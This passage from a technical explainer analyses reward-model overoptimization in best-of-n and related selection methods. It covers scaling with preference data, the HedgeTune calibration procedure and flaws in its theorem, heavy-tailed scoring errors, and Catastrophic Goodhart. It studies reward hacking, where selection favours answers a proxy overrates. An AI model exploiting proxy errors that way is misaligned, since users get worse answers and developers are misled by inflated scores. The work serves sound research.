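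The researchers drew each noisy label at random, with a probability that depended on the difference in gold reward between the two answers. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones. This noise mostly flips labels for pairs with similar gold rewards, whereas Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels uniformly at random. The fits were a little looser than with clean labels. The researchers suspect that the theoretical growth rate appears only after enough comparisons have averaged out the noise.

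The proof for noisy labels gives little support at realistic numbers of comparisons. It includes an allowance for answers that the noisy comparisons rank wrongly. If the noise is as large as the spread of true rewards, this allowance falls below one standard deviation only with around 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The actual loss from noise may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show that.

### How well the data single out the square root

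The abstract reports R² values of 97% to 99% and a better fit than the alternatives. Both claims hold better for clean labels than for noisy ones, where R² falls as low as 0.947. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fits about as well as its square root. With clean labels and best-of-n, R² is 0.990 for log M and 0.992 for the square root. With noisy labels, log M is slightly ahead, at 0.954 against 0.951. Neither difference in prediction error was significant in a paired test. The evidence for the square root is stronger for larger proxies with clean labels. With 4 billion parameters and tilting, for example, the square root reaches 0.970 against 0.963 for log M (p = 0.002). But for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels and tilting, the test again showed no significant difference (p = 1.000).

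The range of M, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, is too narrow to tell the two curves apart easily. Over that range, √(log M) is so close to a straight line in log M that fitting one to the other gives an R² of about 0.998. The experiment does rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve proportional to √M plus a constant reaches an R² of only 0.803, and one linear in M only 0.571. Whichever formula is right, the returns to data diminish, with growth roughly logarithmic in M.

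The proof doesn't explain the fit either. In the simplified problem, comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. The test prompts are all new, so none of their answers had been compared, and the simplified problem would predict no gain. Real proxies do better because they learn features that carry over to new answers, which the simplified problem leaves out.

Even on the training prompts, the proof would not predict the measured growth. The proof compares every pair within a small set, whereas the researchers compared each answer only once. An answer known only to have won a single comparison has an expected reward 0.56σ above average, however many other pairs there are. In the simplified problem, this experiment's data could therefore never give a gain above 0.56σ, and the gain would not keep growing with M. The √(log M) curve for trained reward models is thus empirical,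 and the proof is at most an analogy for it.

The constant factors matter too. If the formula √min(log M, K) held literally, the peak gain would have stopped growing at about 3,000 comparisons, because 8,192 samples amount to only 8.0 nats. Instead, the measured peaks followed the fitted curve up to 300,000 comparisons. The theorem allows this because it fixes the growth rate only up to constants, so a developer cannot tell whether log M or K is the bottleneck just by comparing them.

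### Why an upper limit does not produce a fall

An upper limit on the gain is compatible with a plateau, and the proxy in the proof would produce one. It scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward, as is also the case with normally distributed noise.

An appendix plots gold and proxy reward against n for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, with clean and with noisy labels. Each proxy curve is in units of that proxy's own standard deviation, so the distance between a proxy curve and a gold curve does not measure overoptimization on a common scale. The scaling formula uses only the height of each gold curve's peak, so it does not predict the n at which the peak occurs or how fast gold reward declines afterwards, if it does.

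Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze a setting where a fall does occur. They assume that true and proxy reward lie on the same bounded scale and measure the proxy's root-mean-square error, ε, on ordinary answers from the reference model. The density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹, has an average square of n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected answers can be as large as about √(n/2)·ε.

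A small ε therefore gives little protection at large n. If a proxy is perfect except for one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, yet best-of-n returns such an answer 63% of the time at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall from a good answer grows in proportion to √n·ε, apart from logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and a proxy with the same ε whose errors are spread evenly over all answers may never show a decline as n grows.

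### Setting n from the amount of data

The proof of Aouad and colleagues gives a range of n for each M, at least in the simplified problem. The gain is sure to keep growing, up to constants, until K reaches about log √(2M), and the upper limit stops growing at log(1 + 2M). The usual formula for best-of-n converts these to numbers of samples, if every answer is available:

| Comparisons M | n at K = log √(2M) | n at K = log(1 + 2M) |
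|---|---|---|
| 600 | 93 | 3,300 |
| 4,800 | 270 | 26,000 |
| 38,400 | 750 | 210,000 |
| 300,000 | 2,100 | 1.6 million |

The range is too wide to be a useful rule. With 300,000 comparisons, the two values of n differ by a factor of nearly 800.

Huang and colleagues instead derive a rule for choosing n from the proxy's error ε. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that shrinks as n grows, because good answers are more likely to be among the candidates, and another that grows as √n·ε. The two terms balance when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the squared error fell in proportion to 1/M, where M is the amount of data, the recommended n would grow as the cube root of M, so 500 times as much data would raise it about 8-fold.

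The rule gives a smaller n when good answers are not too rare. If the standard is a typical answer from the top 1%, n should be about 100·log(1/ε), or 460 samples for ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that many samples, the chance of missing the top 1% altogether is about 1%, and drawing more mainly adds risk. Under the same assumption about squared error, 500 times as much data would raise this n only to about 770.

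Neither version of the rule gives a number that a developer could use directly, because the bounds leave out constant factors and ε is hard to measure. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero or unit, so its error is undefined until someone calibrates the scores against known true rewards. Huang and colleagues concede that in practice it may be impossible to know the sample size at which overoptimization begins, especially for a single prompt.

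However many comparisons the 2026 experiment uses, they all cover ordinary answers from the reference model. On average, fewer than one of the 600 answers to a prompt is in the top 0.1% by proxy score, but at n = 8,192 the winner comes from that top 0.1% more than 99.9% of the time. Collecting new comparisons on the answers that selection favors might therefore help more than collecting more of the same kind. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. Under that assumption, splitting the training into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, would raise the final gold reward by β·d·log k, where d is the total distance from the reference model. They did not test this prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

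## The Harvard 2025 experiments on finding the best sample budget

Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing n depends on the reward model's error, which is hard to measure. In June 2025, Khalaf and colleagues at Harvard proposed a more direct approach, in which a developer measures the true reward of a limited set of answers once, then uses those measurements to calculate how strongly to select.

Their definition of inference-time reward hacking covers any selection method in which a single number controls how strongly the method favors high proxy scores. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the strength at which true reward begins to fall. For best-of-n, this threshold is the peak budget.

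### Four shapes of the true-reward curve

The paper names four ways average true reward can respond to stronger selection. The calibration curves below are illustrative, and V(n) follows from the quantile formula.

| Name | True reward as selection strengthens | Example Q(u) | V(n) for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | u | n/(n+1) |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | u²(1 − u) | n/((n+2)(n+3)) |
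| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | 1 − u²(1 − u) | 1 − n/((n+2)(n+3)) |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | 1 − u | 1/(n+1) |

Under reward grokking, the best choice is either one sample or a great many.

### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

Best-of-n gives only coarse control over optimization strength at small budgets, because n is a whole number. Going from one sample to two already shifts the distribution of answers by 0.19 nats, and the best strength may lie in between. Khalaf and colleagues therefore also study two methods whose strength can be adjusted continuously.

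Soft best-of-n, which four of the five researchers had introduced in a separate paper, replaces the strict choice of the top scorer with a weighted lottery:

1. Draw n answers from the reference model.
2. Find the proxy reward of each, expressed here as its score quantile u.
3. Give each answer the weight e^(λu), where λ is a positive number that the developer sets.
4. Pick one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

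The number λ is an inverse temperature. Suppose three candidates have quantiles of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

| λ | Chance of picking u = 0.2 | Chance of picking u = 0.6 | Chance of picking u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 20 | below 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At λ = 0 the scores don't affect the lottery, so the user gets an ordinary answer from the reference model. As λ grows, the method approaches best-of-n.

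For a fixed λ, drawing more candidates strengthens selection only up to a limit. As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of the winner's quantile u approaches a density proportional to e^(λu), which is exponential tilting. For λ = 20, the average quantile in that limit is 0.95 and the KL divergence is 2.0 nats, almost exactly the values for best-of-19. A developer who draws 10,000 candidates with λ = 20 therefore selects about as strongly as one who returns the best of 19.

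Best-of-Poisson makes the number of samples random:

1. Draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. (This distribution describes counts of independent random events, such as calls per hour.)
2. Add one, so that there is always at least one sample, and draw that many answers.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

The average number of samples is μ + 1, where μ can be any positive number. With μ = 0.5, the method draws 1.5 answers on average and moves 0.03 nats from the reference model. The chance that the selected answer's quantile lies below u is u·e^(−μ(1−u)). The factor u is the chance that the one guaranteed draw lies below u, and the exponential is the chance that all the extra draws do.

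Khalaf and colleagues recommend best-of-Poisson partly because it comes close to exponential tilting, which gives the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence. In numerical calculations, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more than this optimum to reach the same average quantile. The advantage is small, since ordinary best-of-n stays within about 0.02 nats of the optimum. It is more useful that best-of-Poisson's parameter can be set continuously. Raising the proxy reward efficiently also doesn't protect against overoptimization, because exponential tilting is optimal only for the proxy.

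### How HedgeTune finds the budget

HedgeTune is the procedure that sets n, λ or μ. It needs no access to the language model's internal probabilities, only a collection of answers:

1. Collect answers from the reference model and find both the proxy reward and the true reward of each.
2. Sort the answers by proxy reward and replace each proxy reward with its score quantile u, separately for each prompt.
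3. From the pairs of quantile and true reward, calculate how much the average true reward would change if selection became slightly stronger.
4. Find the strength at which this marginal gain is zero, using a standard numerical method such as bisection. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number.

In the case of best-of-n, the third and fourth steps amount to solving

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

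for n. The factor that multiplies Q(u) is the derivative of the winner's density n·uⁿ⁻¹ with respect to n. It is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above that level, so a small increase in n takes probability away from answers below the level and gives it to answers above it. At n = 10 the level is 0.905, and at n = 64 it is 0.984. The marginal gain is zero when the two groups have the same average true reward, with each answer weighted by how much probability it gains or loses.

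The paper checks this on a calibration curve with a known solution, Q(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward rises slowly with rank u, peaks at u = 0.92 and falls to zero at u = 1. The quantile formula gives V(n) = 33.97·n/((n+12)(n+13)), which is largest where n² = 12 × 13, or n ≈ 12.49.

| n | Average true reward V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
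| 13 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.32 |
| 156 | 0.19 |

With 156 samples, the returned answer is on average no better than a single random sample. In this example, HedgeTune recovered the exact threshold for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

Soft best-of-n needs a different calculation because its winner has no simple density. A small increase in λ raises the chance of selecting each candidate whose quantile is above the current weighted average and lowers the chance of selecting the others. The marginal gain is the covariance between true reward and quantile within a set of n candidates, averaged over sets. The paper's main text states the condition as one covariance over all selected answers, but the derivation in its appendix supports only the average within sets. The two differ because some sets of candidates are better than others. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee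 of a single threshold does not cover soft best-of-n, and that the usual estimates of its density made the calculation unstable. A developer can instead try a range of λ values and keep the best.

### Testing the claim of a single turning point

HedgeTune looks for a point where the marginal gain is zero. The paper's main theorem is that at most one such point exists for any bounded true reward, whether the method is best-of-n, best-of-Poisson or another that shifts steadily toward higher quantiles.

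The theorem does not support the abstract's claim that the rise and later fall of true reward is "inevitable". It allows "at most one" turning point, so there may be none, and monotonic improvement is one of the paper's own four shapes. However, if Q slopes downward at the very top of the ranking, a large enough n will lower the true reward.

Nor does the theorem hold as worded. The earlier counterexample used a Q that jumped between 0 and 1, but smooth curves can break the limit too. Take Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1. The curve rises until u is about 0.77, falls until about 0.97, and then rises steeply to 1. The quantile formula gives

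V(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100).

| n | V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 0.553 |
| 10 | 0.500 |
| 26 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.581 |
| 1,000 | 0.918 |

Average true reward rises, falls and rises again, so it turns twice. The proof goes wrong as follows:

1. The slope of V(n) is the average of Q(u)·ψ over the winner's density, where ψ = 1/n + log u. Adding a constant to Q does not change this slope, so one can assume that Q is never negative.
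2. The product Q(u)·ψ is then negative for u below e^(−1/n) and positive above, so it changes sign once as u increases.
3. A theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin limits how often an average can change sign when the density shifts steadily upward. The average changes sign no more often than the function being averaged. The proof concludes that the slope of V(n) changes sign at most once.

The third step does not follow, because Karlin's theorem applies to the average of one fixed function, while the product in the second step depends on n and changes sign at a higher point as n grows. If the step were valid, the slope of V(n) could change only from negative to positive, because Karlin's theorem preserves the order of the signs. True reward could then fall and recover but never rise and then fall, which contradicts the paper's example with u¹²(1 − u).

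The paper's Corollary 3 gives a rule for identifying the four shapes from the slope of Q at the two ends of the ranking, but it can fail. Under the rule, upward slopes at both ends mean monotonic improvement. In the example above, the slopes are 1 at the bottom and 91 at the top, yet V(n) falls between n = 4 and n = 26. The slope at the top, if nonzero, still determines whether V(n) rises or falls once n is very large.

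The slope at the bottom is a poor guide to how V(n) behaves at small n. Suppose Q rises linearly from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 0.1, then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1. V(n) declines immediately, from 0.50 for one sample to 0.37 for two, even though the rule classifies this curve as reward hacking, in which V(n) rises before it falls.

In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Khalaf and colleagues still claimed that the true reward has "at most one extremum", without requiring that Q itself switch between rising and falling at most once.

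For the curve with two turns, the HedgeTune equation has two solutions, near 3.8 and 26.2. The first is a local maximum and the second is a local minimum, and HedgeTune could return either, depending on where its search starts. Neither is the best budget, since 1,000 samples give a much higher true reward than both. Even when the equation has only one solution, it may be a minimum, as it is under reward grokking.

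For best-of-n, a developer can avoid these problems without generating more answers than HedgeTune needs. With the pool estimator that Nakano and colleagues described, the same answers are enough to estimate V(n) at every n up to the number of answers per prompt. The full curve shows where V(n) is highest and whether it turns a second time.

### Sixty thousand summaries with a defective scorer

The first experiment used a single prompt, a Reddit post by someone who had just left an eight-year relationship and wanted advice on dating. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the openly available Pythia family wrote 60,000 summaries of the post. A reward model from the same family scored them, and these scores served as the true reward.

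The researchers then built a proxy with a known defect. It equaled the true reward except among the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of answers, where it decreased as the true reward increased.

For each setting, the researchers repeated the selection 300 times on resampled data. They recorded how often the true reward of the chosen answer exceeded that of a random answer by at least 10%. With best-of-n, tested up to n = 1,000, and with best-of-Poisson, this share rose and then fell as the sample budget grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. HedgeTune found the peaks. When the defect was only in the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did 10% better than best-of-n from about 50 samples onward.

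The researchers built the fall into the proxy, so the experiment can show only that the calibration finds a peak when one exists, not how often trained reward models have such a defect. The 10% advantage is over best-of-n with the same number of samples. Best-of-n at its own peak budget would be a stronger baseline, and it needs fewer samples.

### Small reward models trained on simulated preferences

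The second experiment used trained proxies. It started with the answers from Coste and colleagues' replication, 12,600 for each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model from the AlpacaFarm project, trained on human preferences, served as the true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues drew pairs of answers from this collection and labeled the one with the higher true reward as the winner. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 of these comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. They used four random seeds for each combination, for a total of 32 proxies. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million answers in all.

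All three shapes other than monotonic improvement appeared among these proxies:

- In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. This happened even with clean labels, for proxies trained on 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.
- In other runs, true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was n = 1 or λ = 0.
- In some runs with noisy labels, at 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, true reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose suddenly at large n.

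Coste and colleagues had used the same answers and training code and found overoptimization hard to observe without label noise. The newer runs suggest that scarce training data can make it observable even with clean labels.

The effect of more data is harder to interpret. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that a proxy trained on few comparisons can produce a misleading gain at small n before its errors dominate, whereas the errors of a proxy trained on many comparisons may lower true reward from the start. If so, the absence of a peak does not mean that a reward model is safe to use for selection, and more comparisons do not reliably raise the sample budget at which true reward peaks. That would be hard to reconcile with the smooth improvement that Gao and colleagues measured. However, the proxies here are very small, and results vary a lot between training runs.

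Where true reward rose and then fell, the researchers could find a threshold for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n grew, as expected, since a fixed λ limits how strongly the method can select. It therefore protects a developer who draws too many samples, but its answers were no better than those of best-of-n at the right n.

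The true reward in this experiment is again a reward model's score, so a threshold may not mark where human approval peaks. The training comparisons and the 800 test prompts came from the same collection, so some proxies may have been trained on test prompts. The experiment also does not establish how well a budget chosen on some prompts works on others, because the thresholds came from the same curves that the paper reports. A 2026 audit of thirteen reward models tested this with held-out data.

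The conference slides add tests on two sets of exam-style questions with known answers: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The true reward in these tests is whether the answer is correct, so no reward model is needed to approximate it. Khalaf and colleagues report that calibration reduced reward hacking here too, even with 8-billion-parameter proxies.

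### What calibration costs

HedgeTune chooses n by measurement, which requires true rewards. For mathematics or multiple-choice questions, an answer key provides them easily. For open-ended writing, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. Any error in that substitute carries over into the chosen budget. For example, if the judge is biased toward long answers, as the proxy is, the calibration will place the peak at too large an n or find no peak at all.

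The number of scored answers per prompt also limits which budgets a developer can assess, so finding a peak at a few dozen samples takes far fewer scored answers than finding one at several thousand.

The result holds only for the combination of reference model, task and scorer that the developer measured. A score quantile is a rank among the answers of one reference model, so retraining that model or changing its sampling temperature can change Q. A different scorer ranks the answers differently. The 32 proxies had the same architecture, reference model and source of true reward but still produced different shapes, so a developer who replaces the reward model with a newly trained one of the same kind should calibrate again. HedgeTune also sets one strength for all prompts, although an easy question and a hard one may have very different peak budgets.

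Soft best-of-n is also harder to use in practice than ordinary best-of-n, which needs only the order of the candidates. A λ tuned on quantiles requires an estimate of each candidate's quantile on a new prompt, and ranks within a small set of candidates give only a rough estimate. If λ were applied to raw scores instead, its effect would depend on their scale, which can differ between prompts.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), an ICML workshop poster, extends the approach by tuning the reference model's temperature along with the weight on the proxy reward. It can also combine several language models and reward models. Each language model contributes its log-probability and each reward model its reward, multiplied by a weight that reflects how reliable the model is. The method sets these weights using a small set of answers with known true rewards. In experiments on mathematics and on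 questions about images, the calibrated combination improved steadily with more samples and did better than best-of-n. A combination helps less when its members make the same mistakes, because answers that all of them overrate will still be chosen.

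## Which scoring errors make more samples harmful

A developer can measure a reward model's peak budget without learning why that model has a peak and another does not. The cause is the scoring error, mainly how often it takes extreme values and whether it depends on the quality of the answer.

### Normally distributed errors

In the simple model behind the winner's curse, the error is normally distributed and independent of the true reward. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2. The highest-scoring sample's expected score is then √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and half of that expected score is true reward.

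| n | Expected proxy reward of the winner | Expected true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between the columns more than doubles while true reward keeps rising, so a widening gap does not prove that a developer has drawn too many samples.

If scoring errors are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever the quality of the answers, going from one sample to two cannot lower the average true reward. When one answer to a prompt is better than another by d, the worse answer is selected only if its error exceeds the other's by more than d. The difference between the two errors is as likely to be positive as negative, so this happens at most half the time. This holds for any error distribution. For some of the small reward models that Khalaf and colleagues trained, true reward fell from the start, so the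 errors of those models must have depended on the quality of the answers.

### What an extreme score reveals

With more than two samples, independent errors can do harm if extreme errors are common enough. Gui and colleagues worked out the limit of best-of-n for independent errors and a true reward with a maximum value.

| Distribution of the error | How its tail shrinks | Average true reward as n grows without limit |
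|---|---|---|
| Normal | Faster than any exponential | Approaches the highest possible value |
| Laplace (two exponential curves back to back) | Exponentially | Levels off between the average and the highest value |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | More slowly than any exponential | Returns to the average of a random answer |

The explanation is how much can be inferred from an extreme score. Suppose half of all answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a true reward of 0. An answer with a score of 10 is either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. Under a standard normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right. An error of 9 is only 2.7 times as likely under a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and 1.5 times as likely under Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom.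 Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The table gives the share of right answers among answers with a given score.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

In general, the result depends on how steeply the log density of the error falls at very large errors. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the rate of fall at an error of t is t/σ², which grows without limit. For a Laplace error with scale b, the rate is constant at 1/b, and for Student's t it shrinks to zero. If λ is the limit of this rate, then among answers with extremely high scores, the share at each level r of true reward is proportional to its usual share times e^(λr). If λ is infinite, only the best answers remain. If λ is zero, every level keeps its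 usual share, so an extremely high score gives no information about quality.

When scoring errors have heavy tails, the best-of-n curve has a peak if best-of-n beats a random answer at any n. In the right-or-wrong example, Gui and colleagues calculate that the curve peaks at 5 samples for Student's t errors with 1 degree of freedom, at 11 samples with 3 degrees, and at 22 to 24 samples with 5. Tripling the size of the errors lowers the peak but hardly changes the number of samples at which it occurs.

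The same analysis shows that more samples never do harm when errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. This holds for any distribution of true reward. For any other density of independent errors, some right-or-wrong task has a calibration curve that falls somewhere.

### Errors that are larger for bad answers

Real scoring errors may well depend on the quality of the answer; a reward model could, for instance, score bad answers more erratically than good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that this can reverse the favorable result for normal errors. If the error is normal but its standard deviation depends on the true reward, then as n grows, best-of-n returns answers from the level of true reward where the standard deviation is largest. If that is the lowest level, best-of-n approaches the worst possible result, which is far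 worse than a random answer.

More samples can be harmful even if the scores of wrong answers are only slightly more spread out than those of right answers. Suppose half of the answers are right and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 for wrong ones. At a score of 3, 75% of answers are right. The share is 56% at a score of 5, 32% at 6 and 2% at 8. At a very high score s, the spread affects the logarithm of the density in proportion to s², while the difference in means affects it only in proportion to s, so the wider spread of wrong answers eventually outweighs the higher mean of right ones. In this example, best-of-n accuracy rises from 50% with one sample to about 74% near 30 samples, then falls to about 64% at 3,000 and drops below 50% only at around 50,000.

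Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the same mechanism by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. At small n, the result depends largely on the average scores of right and wrong answers, and at large n it depends on the spreads of those scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the four combinations of which group has the higher average and which has the wider spread produce the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues described.

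| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises toward 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward 0% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% |

For the second row, they estimate the turning point by setting the approximate maximum of the right answers' scores, μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n), equal to that of the wrong answers' scores, μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n). This gives

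n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

In the example above, n* is 2,981, about a hundred times the number of samples at which accuracy peaks. Yano and colleagues report that n* lies close to the best n in their simulations, but they state that it marks where the wrong answers catch up, not the exact optimum. Accuracy starts to fall well before that, as soon as extra samples make wrong answers win more often. The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.25 to 1.5 lowers n* from 2,981 to 7.

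### The shape theorem and rare defects

All of these declines obey the shape theorem of Gui and colleagues, by which V(n) never has more turns than the calibration curve Q. For a curve with one peak, the proof is short:

1. The gain from one more sample is the sum of all the small rises and falls of Q, each weighted by uⁿ(1 − u), where u is the quantile at which it occurs.
2. Let u* be the quantile at which Q peaks. Dividing the gain by u*ⁿ does not change its sign, and the weights become (u/u*)ⁿ(1 − u).
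3. The rises lie below u*, so their weights shrink as n grows. The falls lie above u*, so their weights grow.
4. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger n, and V(n) has at most one peak.

For curves with more turns, the proof follows the pattern of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial by counting sign changes among its coefficients. Q's rises and falls do not depend on n, unlike those of the function in the proof by Khalaf and colleagues.

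A scoring error that affects only the top fraction δ of scores can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true reward. This limit is about 10% of that range at n = 0.1/δ and 63% at n = 1/δ, so the error has little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

Rare heavy-tailed errors are easy to miss. Suppose the error is normally distributed for all but one answer in a million, and heavy-tailed for that one. As n grows, the average true reward of best-of-n still eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because the heavy-tailed errors account for nearly all of the most extreme scores. But at 10,000 samples, the average true reward differs from what it would be under purely normal error by at most 1% of the range of true reward. A developer who fits a normal distribution to the bulk of the errors would not detect the heavy tail.

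### The 162 synthetic settings

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that combined three distributions of true reward, nine types of error and six correlations between proxy and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. In each of the 162 settings, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 was entirely above zero.

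In the main 54 settings, true reward is spread evenly over an interval, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which matches the assumption that it has a highest value.

| Type of error | Result up to n = 512, over six correlations |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout in all six |
| Laplace | No declines; five inconclusive plateaus |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | Rose throughout in all six |
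| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | No confirmed declines |
| Student's t, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 degrees of freedom | Declined in all 24 |
| Normal, multiplied by the true reward | Rose throughout in all six |

In theory, the advantage over a random answer shrinks toward zero for every Student's t error, including the one with 30 degrees of freedom, but only in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512 this factor is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. An experiment that ends at 512 samples therefore cannot distinguish a slightly heavy tail from a harmless one.

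A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 samples to 32 and shrank the drop from the peak to n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at 128 samples and the drop was only 0.02.

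When the true reward was either right or wrong, 28 of 54 settings declined. When it followed a normal distribution, 17 did. A normal distribution has no highest value, so the theorem does not apply, and very good answers can score as high as answers with extreme scoring errors.

Another 12 settings tested errors whose size depended on answer quality. When errors were larger for better answers, true reward was highest at n = 512 for all six correlations. When errors were larger for worse answers, up to 7.4 times as large for the worst as for the best, true reward eventually declined as n increased in four of the six settings. In the most extreme of these, true reward peaked at 4 samples and then dropped by 1.94. The highest possible true reward was 1.73, so the result at 512 samples was worse than the average for a random answer. In another of the four, the proxy ranked pairs of answers correctly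 83% of the time, which many developers would consider good.

The simulations mostly satisfy the assumptions of the theorems, so their agreement with the theorems confirms the calculations but cannot show which type of error a trained reward model has.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already linked heavy tails to failure in reinforcement learning. They prove that a penalty on KL divergence cannot be relied on to prevent such failure if the proxy reward of the reference model's answers is heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, some model reaches that average proxy reward with a KL divergence as small as one likes. They construct it as follows:

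1. Choose a very high score t and raise the probability of answers that score above t until they make up a share c/t of all answers.
2. These answers each score more than t, so they raise the average proxy reward by about c or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the reference model's chance of scoring above t. With heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

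For example, suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, one answer in a thousand now scores above 10,000. This raises the average proxy reward by more than 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. The other 999 answers are as good as before. If the extreme scores come from error, the model is no better than the reference model despite its much higher proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

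The theorem makes no assumption about how error and true reward are related, but it only shows that such a model exists, and best-of-n cannot produce it. To return an answer above 10,000 one time in a thousand, best-of-n would need about a billion samples, a KL divergence of 19.7 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for proxy rewards whose chance of exceeding x shrinks like exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. The average winning score then grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure. This limits only the proxy reward, and true reward can still peak and fall.

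Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem about keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is closer to best-of-n. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining answers returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' result. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit. Gui and colleagues assume that true reward has a maximum, so in their analysis best-of-n can only approach that maximum.

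These results require the error to be independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward and is never heavy-tailed, yet selection achieves nothing in the end. True reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the mean and is zero for all others, so almost all extreme scores come from mediocre answers.

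Kwa and colleagues suggest that compressing a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed or bounded one can sometimes prevent the failure in reinforcement learning. But best-of-n still selects the same sample if the compression preserves the order of the scores.

### The error tails of real reward models

Evidence about real reward models is limited, partly because measuring their error requires the true reward. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores instead, because a light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error. They tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter one called Starling. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random strings looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous.

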